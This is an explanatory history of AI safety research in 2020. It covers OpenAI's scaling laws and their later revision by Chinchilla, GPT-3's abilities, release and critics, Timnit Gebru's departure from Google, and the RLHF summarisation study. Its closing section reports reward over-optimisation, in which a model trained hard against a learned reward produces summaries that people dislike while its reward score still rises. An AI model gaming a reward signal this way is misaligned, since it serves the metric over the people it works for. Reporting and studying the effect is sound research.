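# AI safety in 2020: GPT-3, scaling laws and biological anchors

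## The field in early 2020 and the scaling laws for language models

AI safety is the research field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their designers or users want. In 2020 the field was small, and most people in it worried less about existing systems than about later ones that might match or surpass humans at most tasks. That year researchers at the company OpenAI measured how language models (neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of text) improve with size, and then built a very large one, GPT-3. They also trained models on human judgments of summaries. By December, several senior people behind this work were leaving. Open Philanthropy, a funder, also released a long draft forecast that year of when AI might transform the world.

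The oldest organisation in the field was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit founded in 2000 that did mostly mathematical work, much of it unpublished. University centres included the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. OpenAI in San Francisco and DeepMind, Google's laboratory in London, were building advanced AI and also had safety teams. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It gave MIRI $4.38 million in 2020, according to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020). MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million that year. Alex Flint, in *Reflections on Larks’ 2020 AI alignment literature review*, remarked that much of the best research came from large organisations that neither needed nor accepted more money.

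The COVID-19 pandemic scattered these groups. MIRI moved most of its operations out of Berkeley in March, and many of its researchers spent the year in shared quarantine houses in the countryside. They liked the arrangement because they tried and dropped ideas faster. By December MIRI was considering a move away from Berkeley, partly because so many of its people had already relocated. Workshops that had brought newcomers into the field became hard to hold, and several groups spent less than they had planned, including CHAI, which spent about a fifth less.

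Much of the year's conceptual work appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical posts. Evan Hubinger of MIRI compared eleven proposals for building safe advanced AI by whether each set the right training objective, whether the resulting system would pursue that objective, and whether the method could compete with less careful ones. Richard Ngo restated the basic argument for concern, that if humanity builds machines more intelligent than people, it might become only the second most powerful species. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" described agents mathematically without taking the boundary between agent and environment as given. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's "infra-Bayesianism" dealt with reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false.

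Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, examined how 29 research directions might lower or raise the risk of human extinction. Their central term is "prepotence". A prepotent AI would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and humanity could not stop it. They argued that a system could be dangerous in this way without reaching human-level intelligence. In a follow-up post, Critch rated whole areas of AI research by their value for human survival.

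In December, MIRI admitted that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". The programme had looked for foundations for alignable AI that did not depend on gradient descent, the method of adjusting a neural network step by step that underlies modern machine learning. Nate Soares, MIRI's director, said progress had been too slow, given how soon he thought advanced AI might arrive. MIRI continued its older theoretical work for the time being, but by the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it had turned towards policy and public outreach. Gradient descent was meanwhile producing very good results, which OpenAI had quantified in January.

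### What OpenAI measured

The numbers are in the work of Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which OpenAI published on 23 January. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's performance changes as its size, its data or the computing power behind it grows. To read the formulas one needs a few terms:

- A **parameter** is one of the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Their count, N, is the model's size.
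- A **token** is the unit of text a language model reads and predicts, on average somewhat less than a word. D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- **Loss**, L, measures how badly a model predicts text. At each position the model spreads probability over all possible next tokens. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many positions. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of one in ten, and lower is better.
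- **Compute**, C, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan and colleagues often used a larger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

The team trained many transformers, the type of network behind nearly all modern language models. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters, and the training sets from 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Two design choices mattered later. First, the researchers left embedding parameters out of the parameter count, N, because the trends looked cleaner without them. These parameters are the tables that turn each token and each position into a list of numbers the network can work on. Second, unless they were testing something else, they trained every model on the same schedule of 250,000 steps of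 about half a million tokens each, or about 130 billion tokens per model.

When neither of the other two factors held a model back, the loss followed a power law in each:

L(N) = (Nc / N)^0.076, with Nc ≈ 8.8 × 10^13 parameters

L(D) = (Dc / D)^0.095, with Dc ≈ 5.4 × 10^13 tokens

L(C) = (Cc / C)^0.050, with Cc ≈ 3.1 × 10^8 petaflop/s-days

The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning. The exponents matter more because they determine how fast the loss falls. For a model of 1.5 billion parameters, the first formula gives a loss of about 2.3. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or 0.84, a reduction of about 16%. Ten times the data reduces it by about 20%, and ten times the compute, spent as well as possible, by about 11%. These returns diminish sharply, and halving the loss through compute would take about a million times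 as much (2^20). But the trends were very regular. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude and the model-size trend over six, and the team saw no sign of either bending at the upper end.

Other features of the network had little effect on the loss. With N fixed, a model 6 layers deep and 4,288 units wide came within 3% of the loss of one 48 layers deep and 1,600 wide. The models did slightly worse on other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, than on web pages, but the gap stayed nearly constant, so changes that lowered the loss on the training text also lowered it on other text. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without reference to what its molecules are doing.

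### How to spend a compute budget

A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of training text as C^0.27, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 5.4 times larger (10^0.73) and trained on only 1.9 times as much text (10^0.27).

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", because large models learn more from each token than small ones do. It is therefore more efficient to train a large model and stop early, when its loss is about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Compared with the more usual practice of training to within about 2% of that level, this approach reaches the same loss with a model 2.7 times larger but 65% less compute.

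They also gave a simple way to count compute, which people in the field still use:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

For each token, a language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, so training takes about six operations per parameter per token. GPT-3, which OpenAI built later in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 1.75 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. That year's forecasts of transformative AI also used counts of this kind. GPT-3 trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter, which is very little by later standards. Under the constants in the January paper, the optimal ratio for this much compute would have been even lower, with a model of 300 billion parameters or more trained on under 200 billion tokens.

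### A contradiction in the equations

Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their results could not all be true at very large scale. A model that is too big for its data overfits, meaning it learns accidents of the training text that do not carry over to new text. They had found that preventing this requires data to grow roughly as N^0.74, so a model eight times larger needs about five times the text. If model size grows with compute as they recommended, data must grow as C^0.54, or about 3.5 times for each tenfold increase in compute. Their recipe for efficient training increased data only 1.9 times. A model trained by the recipe would eventually have too little data, even if no text was repeated in training.

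The two predictions for the loss also conflict. Along the recommended path, the loss falls as C^−0.05 under the compute law but can fall only as C^−0.03 under the data law. The curves cross at around 10^4 petaflop/s-days, with 10^12 parameters, 10^12 tokens and a loss of about 1.7. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data could support. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" warns that these figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. It says the obvious interpretation is that the laws break down at or before the crossing. It also offers a bolder conjecture that a transformer may by then have extracted all the reliable information in text, in which case 1.7 would estimate how unpredictable language is in itself.

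"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" described the point where its scaling laws would cross as many orders of magnitude away. Within the same year, GPT-3's training run used about 3,650 petaflop/s-days, roughly a third of the compute needed to reach that point.

For AI safety, the more important caution was that a smooth fall in loss, the average prediction error, need not mean a smooth rise in abilities. Kaplan and colleagues borrowed the physicists' phrase "more is different" and pointed to economic growth, where the steady total doesn't show which inventions produced it. One could forecast the loss of a model ten times larger with some confidence and still not know what it would be able to do. GPT-3 soon gave people reason to think about this problem. Kaplan and colleagues also admitted that they had no solid theory of why any of the laws held, and so could not say when to trust them.

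### Chinchilla and the advice on data

For two years developers mostly followed the advice to use extra compute for larger models. Then Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, re-estimated the best split of compute between model size and training data in three ways. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens.

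First they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and picked out, for each amount of compute, the run with the lowest loss. Next they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the bottom of the resulting curve. Last, they fitted a formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here E is the loss that no model could avoid, the second term is the penalty for a finite model, and the third is the penalty for finite data. The three methods gave exponents for model size of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, compared with Kaplan's 0.73. Model size and data should therefore grow about equally, each by a factor of about 3.2 when compute grows tenfold.

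To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, on more than four times as much text, using the same amount of compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher, GPT-3 and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on a wide range of tasks. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher. It also took much less compute to run than Gopher.

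| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

At Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, GPT-3's training compute would have been enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. Chinchilla's head-to-head test is stronger evidence than any curve fit, and the field largely accepted the result. The new advice also eases the contradiction that Kaplan and colleagues had found. If model size grows only as C^0.50, where C is compute, the 2020 rule for avoiding overfitting requires data to grow as C^0.37 (0.74 × 0.50). Under the new advice, data grows faster than that, as C^0.50.

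### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the training schedule. Developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) on a planned schedule during training, and results are best when the schedule ends at the same time as the training. Kaplan's team had used one long schedule for all models and measured losses partway through. These losses were too high, which made short training on less data look worse than it was. Kaplan's team had compared schedules on a model of 3 million parameters and concluded that the choice was mostly irrelevant, though they listed as a caveat that they had not tried higher learning rates on short runs. Hoffmann and colleagues added that many of the 2020 models were very small, under 100 million parameters, and that the trend curves slightly at larger scale.

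Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found this explanation incomplete and traced most of the gap to leaving embedding parameters out of the parameter count. One of the small 2020 models, with 2 layers and a width of 128, has about 0.4 million parameters in its layers but about 6.6 million in its embedding tables, which have a row for each of 50,257 tokens and 1,024 positions. The 48-layer model with a width of 1,600 has almost 1.5 billion parameters in its layers and only about 82 million in its tables. As models grow through this range, the count without embeddings therefore rises much faster than the full count, and a curve fitted to it overstates how quickly the best model size grows with compute.

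To check, Pearce and Song started from Chinchilla's formula, simulated models of the sizes Kaplan's team had used, and left embeddings out of the parameter count. The exponent came out between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. They then trained five real models and got 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Changing from Kaplan's kind of schedule to Chinchilla's raised the exponent slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas on Hoffmann's account it should have fallen. These five models were tiny, with at most 4.6 million parameters, so the experiment does not settle how much schedules matter for large ones. The embeddings explanation is firmer because it follows from how the two teams counted parameters.

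Chinchilla's own figures also needed correcting. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues tried to replicate the third method, the fitted formula, and corrected what they believed were minor errors in the fitting. Their constants raise the exponent for model size from 0.46 to 0.51, which is in line with the other two methods and leaves the practical advice unchanged.

### Scaling laws in 2026

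Researchers still use formulas of this kind, and Chinchilla's has held up better than Kaplan's. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tests both by fitting them to training runs that share a single ratio of tokens to parameters, then using them to predict the loss of runs at other ratios. On average, Kaplan's formula accounted for about half of the variation in loss (an R² of 0.50), while Chinchilla's had an R² of 0.78. Part of this gap came from fits in which the optimiser had barely moved some of the constants in Kaplan's formula from their starting values, so the comparison slightly understates that formula's accuracy.

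Part of Kaplan's 2020 formula is still useful. It combines model size and data in a single bracket, whereas Chinchilla's formula adds a separate penalty for each. *Skaling* (2026) uses that feature of Kaplan's law with Chinchilla's exponents. On one full set of training runs, the hybrid cut the error in predictions for larger models by about two thirds compared with Chinchilla's formula, and for larger data sets by more than half, but it was barely better for the most distant predictions.

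The exponents now seem less like facts of nature. *Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) treats them as estimates that vary with the model and the method, and takes the need to balance model size against data as the lasting lesson. *Chinchilla Scaling* mentions evidence that higher-quality text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

The 2020 and 2022 recipes both minimise only the compute used in training. A company that expects to run a model for millions of users also pays for every answer. A smaller model trained for longer can cost less over its lifetime, even though a larger one would have made better use of the training compute. Kaplan and colleagues had already pointed this out in an appendix. By their equations, a model 0.6 times the optimal size reaches the same loss with about 20% more training compute.

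## GPT-3: what it could do, how it was released and how people read it

On 28 May 2020 OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020), its paper on GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI also trained seven smaller versions on the same amount of text, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The loss kept falling as the models grew, almost exactly as the scaling laws predicted. Most of the paper is about what the models could do, which the loss did not measure.

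### Learning from examples in the prompt

Until then, developers usually adapted a language model to a task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Few-shot learning does without the further training. The user puts a handful of examples into the prompt, the text that the model is to continue:

```
Translate English to French.
bread = pain
milk = lait
cheese =
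```

The model predicts the next token as usual, and the most likely continuation here is "fromage". Its parameters don't change, and it carries nothing over to the next prompt. GPT-3 could take in 2,048 tokens at a time, which left room for 10 to 100 examples on most tasks. The team also tested it with a single example (one-shot) and with only an instruction (zero-shot).

GPT-2 had shown some ability to learn from its prompt in 2019, but it answered only 4% of the questions in one standard set. In 2020, Brown and colleagues showed for the first time that larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. One of their tests required the model to supply the last word of a passage. When they added fill-in-the-blank examples to the prompt, the smallest model's accuracy fell by almost 20%, while GPT-3's rose from 76% to 86%. Nobody had designed the network to learn this way. The ability improved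 simply because the models were larger, so developers could no longer list beforehand everything a new model might be used for.

### Results and failures

The table gives GPT-3's percentage accuracy on five tests. T5 was an 11-billion-parameter Google model fine-tuned to answer questions.

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Several examples | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 (T5) |
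| Natural Questions (search queries) | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 (T5) |
| SAT analogies | 53.7 | 59.1 | 65.2 | 57 (average college applicant) |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 | – |
| Reversing a word | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | – |

On TriviaQA, GPT-3 answered without searching any documents and beat a system that scored 68.0% and could search 21 million of them. The analogy test used multiple-choice questions with five options each, like those on the American college entrance exam until 2005.

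Arithmetic improved much more abruptly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time and failed at almost everything harder. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right and 80% of the three-digit ones, but only about a quarter of the four-digit problems. To see whether it had memorised the answers, the researchers searched the training text for the 2,000 three-digit additions and 2,000 three-digit subtractions in their test, and found 17 of the additions and 2 of the subtractions. The search covered only two ways of writing a problem and would have missed a printed table, for example, but with so few matches, memorisation is unlikely to explain a score of 80%. GPT-3's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation, such as failing to carry a one.

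Leaked test questions were a more serious worry. OpenAI had tried to remove them from the training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues instead rescored GPT-3 on only the questions that had no long overlap with the training text, and most results barely changed. They marked two results as doubtful, including one on a set of 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, 132 of which appeared in the training text.

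GPT-3 was weak at comparing two sentences. ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, using questions that people wrote to fool language models. All the smaller models scored at chance, about 33%, and GPT-3 showed what the paper calls "signs of life" only in the last of three rounds. GPT-3 also did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. None of the models could reverse the letters of a word. They processed tokens rather than letters, which probably made tasks involving single letters harder.

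GPT-3 could write news articles that people could barely tell from real ones, which the team called "a concerning milestone". The team gave each model three real articles as examples, then had it write articles of about 200 words to go with 25 titles and subtitles from a news website. For each model, around 80 people in the United States read a mixture of real and machine-written articles and judged which were which. Another group did the same for a deliberately bad model, which was small, was given no example articles and chose its words more randomly. Readers were right 86% of the time about the bad model, 76% about the smallest normal one and 52% about GPT-3, where guessing gives 50%. They were also right 52% of the time about GPT-3 when the articles were about 500 words long.

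The experiment tested GPT-3's writing style more than its reporting. GPT-3 had only a headline to work from, so it invented the facts, and readers judged the text without knowing the real story. A convincing style is still enough to produce false news cheaply.

### From paper to product

In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2 because it feared misuse. With GPT-3, it kept the parameters private and sold access. On 11 June 2020 it opened an API, which let other companies' software send text to the model on OpenAI's computers and get a continuation back. The API began as a free two-month private trial, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI (2020) said that sales would pay for its research, that few others could afford to run such large models, and that it could cut off anyone who misused the service. It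 reviewed applications before they went live and forbade uses such as harassment, spam and fake grassroots campaigns.

The paper had attracted little attention, but the samples that early users posted in July caused a stir. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the hype "way too much" and said the model "sometimes makes very silly mistakes" (quoted in Mind Matters, 2020). In September The Guardian ran an opinion piece under the headline "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" A note below the piece explained that people had supplied the instructions and the opening lines, that GPT-3 had produced eight essays, and that editors had spliced together the best parts. Critics objected that the headline hid this human work and that readers could not see how bad the discarded text was.

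On 22 September OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in OpenAI the year before. Microsoft (2020) described the licence as exclusive. Asked what that meant, a spokesperson told Gizmodo that Microsoft would have "unique access to the code behind the GPT-3 model". Other users kept their access through the API. GeekWire quoted MIT Technology Review's complaint that OpenAI was "supposed to benefit humanity" and was now benefiting one very rich company. Some people later thought the turn to commercial products might have been one reason for the departures from OpenAI at the end of the year.

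In October researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities met to discuss GPT-3. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that some participants thought developers had only six to nine months before others could reproduce their results. They wanted the leading companies to use that time to set norms. Participants also asked who should get access to such models and why, but left the question open.

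Hardly anyone outside OpenAI could hold GPT-3 back, and none of the measures described here obliged a company to test such a model before selling it. The paper's section on broader impacts reports, for example, that the model associated 83% of 388 occupations more with men than with women, but OpenAI wrote that section and drew its own conclusions. NeurIPS, the conference that accepted the paper, began that year to require a statement of each paper's possible effects on society, but this had no bearing on a product launch. In April, Miles Brundage of OpenAI and dozens of co-authors had published a report on "verifiable claims", which proposed voluntary measures such as outside audits and rewards for finding flaws. The European Commission's white paper of February proposed rules for high-risk uses of AI, but the resulting law came only in 2024. The Global Partnership on AI, which launched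 in June, had 18 countries and the EU as members by December, according to Stanford's AI Index (2021), but its working groups had no power over companies. In the United States, the Congress of 2019 and 2020 considered 173 pieces of legislation that dealt with or mentioned AI, civilian agencies had about $1.1 billion for AI research in 2020, and a presidential order in December set principles for the government's own use of AI.

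### The argument over scale

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen gave the boldest reading of GPT-3 in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). The hypothesis is that intelligence comes from applying simple learning methods to varied experience on a very large scale, so more compute and data will keep producing more general ability. Gwern had suspected that the gains from scale would be fading by 100 billion parameters, but they were not. GPT-3 also used a design from 2018 and learned only from text, which left obvious room for improvement.

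Gwern suggested how guessing the next word could teach a network general skills. On this account, a large network contains a vast number of smaller candidate models. Those that memorise answers or rely on superficial cues are the easiest to learn and do well at first. But the internet contains far more sums than a network can store, so a procedure that actually adds eventually predicts the text better than a list of answers does. If the text poses enough different kinds of problem, the same pressure favours general methods for working out what a new problem requires. Some people thought GPT-3 was already too expensive, and Gwern replied that a version 100 times larger would cost about a hundredth as much as the Manhattan Project.

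In "GPT-3: a disappointing paper", the blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, described the new model as "just a bigger GPT-2" and doubted that the examples in the prompt taught it much. The score on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, rose with the first example and then, in nostalgebraist's reading of the paper's chart, stayed pretty flat. For arithmetic, the team used 50 solved problems, more than anyone who can add would need to understand the task. The team ran the most interesting test, using an invented word correctly after reading its definition, only six times.

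One commenter answered that OpenAI had predicted with GPT-2 that the same design would become more capable as it grew, and had confirmed it. Nostalgebraist replied that on many individual tests the curves were flattening out well below the scores of fine-tuned models. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* plots scores against loss. Scores on most kinds of task rise at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stay flat for a long time and then climb quickly, so a flat curve in 2020 was weak evidence that it would stay flat.

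Brown and colleagues admitted that they could not tell how much GPT-3 learned a task from the prompt and how much it recognised one from training. Nostalgebraist developed this point in a July 2021 draft, *larger language models may disappoint you*, arguing that a few-shot score depends on whether the model can work out which task is meant as well as whether it can do it, and that larger models improve at both. BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model about 500 times smaller, had done about as well as GPT-3 on most of the tests, so either the prompts failed to bring out most of what GPT-3 could do or the extra size had added very little. The draft predicted that larger models would be very useful but not "smart" in any way GPT-3 wasn't, and would remain weak at abstract reasoning. Nostalgebraist no longer fully endorsed the draft by the time it appeared in November 2021.

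### Reasoning and meaning

In August, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a collection of GPT-3's failures of common sense in MIT Technology Review. In one example, a thirsty person absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink the mixture and die. Marcus and Davis concluded that the model had learned how words go together but nothing about how the world works. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague who had it ran the tests.

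Defenders replied that a system trained to continue text may well give an odd story an odd ending, and that a bad answer does not show that the model lacked a good one. As Gwern repeated in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), sampling can prove "the presence of knowledge but not the absence". This is right about any single failure, but it also lets a defender blame every failure on the prompt, and users still have to rely on the answers the model actually gives.

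In "Climbing towards NLU", which won an award at a leading conference that July, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system that learns only from the form of language has nothing to learn meaning from, regardless of its test scores. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends by them, which usually involves things outside language. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who talk through an undersea cable, and a very clever octopus that taps it. The octopus learns the patterns well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk. But when the other person is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never come across a stick or a bear.

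Some participants in the October workshop disagreed about what meaning is. Tamkin and colleagues report the view that it may lie in the relations between expressions, in which case a model could learn it from text. One person thought enough text would contain "natural experiments" from which a model could work out causes, much as economists do. Others thought the question was irrelevant to performance and pointed to a player who won the French Scrabble championships without speaking French. Bender and Koller allowed that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with something else, such as pictures, or from computer programs paired with tests of what they should do.

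### "Stochastic Parrots" and Timnit Gebru's exit

That autumn Bender wrote another paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", with Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, and others. A "stochastic parrot" is their name for a system that strings words together by probability without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other problems with large models. It argues that training them takes a great deal of energy and money, and that the people who suffer most from climate change are the least likely to benefit. It also argues that text from the web over-represents the views of those who post most, and that there is too much of it for anyone to document properly. According to the paper, the race to build larger models was drawing effort away from other research, and readers tend to trust fluent text even when nobody is accountable for it. The paper asks developers to weigh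 these problems before building a model, and to choose and document their data with care.

The GPT-3 paper partly addressed the question of energy use. Training had used a lot of energy, but Brown and colleagues estimated that the finished model could write 100 pages using about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. This estimate gives little indication of the total energy used once millions of people use such models.

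In November Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked who had objected and why, set out conditions, and wrote that if Google could not meet them she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent a message to an internal mailing list criticising how the company treated women and minorities. On 2 December Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, and gave that message as a reason for not waiting.

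Gebru said that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had resigned when the company declined her conditions. On either account, Google had asked its researchers to withdraw a paper criticising a technology it was building. Dean said the paper had reached its reviewers a day before the deadline, when they needed two weeks, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Members of Gebru's team answered that Google rarely enforced the two-week rule. Thousands of people, many of them Google employees, signed a protest letter. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, apologised for the distress the episode had caused but did not say that Google had fired her. The AI Index calls her departure a dismissal and lists it among the five AI ethics stories with the most news coverage in 2020.

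### What later models have settled

Events have supported Gwern's view of what language models could become able to do. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model Claude, according to "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (Understanding AI, November 2026). He released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. "Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis" (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) reports that Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. So nostalgebraist was wrong to forecast that little would come of language models' abstract reasoning, and Gwern's guess in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that mathematics might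 be the next surprise was a good one. Marcus and Davis described GPT-3 accurately, but the faults they found were not permanent limits of language models.

Scale alone may not have been enough, since developers now train their models extensively by trial and error and let them use tools, in addition to making them predict text. Brown and colleagues had written that prediction alone would probably reach its limits, and had suggested learning goals from people. In 2022 Gwern wrongly expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. The success of OpenAI's ChatGPT later that year persuaded them to do so.

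Other disputes of 2020 are not about how capable models are. A correct proof cannot show whether Claude means what it writes in Bender and Koller's sense, and their argument was about systems that learn only from text, whereas current models also learn from images, human ratings and the results of running code. A model that reasons better may still have learned from text that leaves out some people's views. Making computation cheaper does not settle who should bear the cost, and it may lead companies to use more computation. As for power, OpenAI decided largely by itself in 2020 who could use GPT-3 and on what terms, and such decisions matter more as models become more capable.

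## Learning to summarise from human feedback, and the departures from OpenAI

OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict text, but the most likely next words are often not what a user wants. Another team at the company, led by Paul Christiano, was working on a way to train models on people's judgments instead. In September 2020, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) showed that this method worked well for summaries. The technique, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), later helped turn OpenAI's language models into ChatGPT.

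The team chose summaries because people can judge them fairly easily but nobody has a good formula for their quality. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one a person wrote. Developers could also train a model to imitate human summaries, but then it learns from bad ones as well as good ones, and the training does not penalise an invented fact more than an odd synonym. A false summary does little harm and is easy to spot, but Stiennon and colleagues were also thinking of later, more capable systems, which may make subtler mistakes with worse consequences.

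### From comparisons to a trained model

The posts came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with their own short summary, marked "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read). The team kept 123,169 posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. They first fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to imitate these summaries. The rest of the method starts from the resulting "supervised" models.

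First, paid workers read a post and two summaries of it and picked the better summary. In a similar OpenAI project in 2019, workers had favoured summaries that copied whole sentences, but the researchers thought those summaries were poor. This time the researchers trained the workers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking their choices. Workers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. The workers spent thousands of hours on the task, and the published data set has 64,832 comparisons.

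Next, the team trained a reward model, a network that reads a post x and a summary y and gives the summary a score, r(x, y). For each comparison the loss was

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred summary) − r(x, other summary) )

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z) turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. If the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the reward model gives the first summary a 73% chance of being the preferred one. If the worker did prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If the worker chose the other, the loss is 1.31, and training moves the two scores towards the worker's choice. Only differences matter here, so the team shifted the scale afterwards to give the Reddit users' own summaries an average score of zero.

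Finally, the language model wrote summaries, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO adjusted the language model to earn more reward. The full reward was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

Here π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives the summary, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the original supervised model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a summary scores 1.2 but the model in training is 1,000 times more likely to write it than the supervised model. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × ln(1,000), or about 0.35, so the reward falls to 0.85. The average of the logarithm over the model's own summaries is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

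The penalty stops the model from repeating one kind of answer. It also keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are more reliable.

### What people preferred

People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The 6.7-billion-parameter model did better still, and workers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark of seven, compared with 23% of the human-written ones. Although it was trained only on Reddit posts, it also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

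The trained models wrote longer summaries, which cover more of a post, and this extra length explained about a third of the larger model's advantage over its supervised version. After the researchers controlled for length, people still preferred the larger trained model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time.

The reward model could detect some small differences in meaning. When the researchers swapped who did what in a summary, the larger reward model scored the correct version higher 97% of the time. But it was biased towards longer summaries. When workers had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

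The final stage of training the larger model took about 320 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor), and the human comparisons were also expensive. The team could not afford to spend as much on well-written example summaries, so the experiment does not show how well plain imitation would have worked with them. Some of the gain may therefore have come from careful data collection rather than from reinforcement learning.

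### Over-optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising a model too strongly against its reward model. Using an earlier version of the reward model, they trained a series of language models with weaker and weaker penalties and asked people to compare the summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries. With more, people liked them less and less, even though the reward model predicted that they were still improving. Eventually, people tended to prefer the summaries that the reward model scored lower. One of these models summarised a post by a 28-year-old who kept putting off gymnastics as a string of misspelt, angry phrases.

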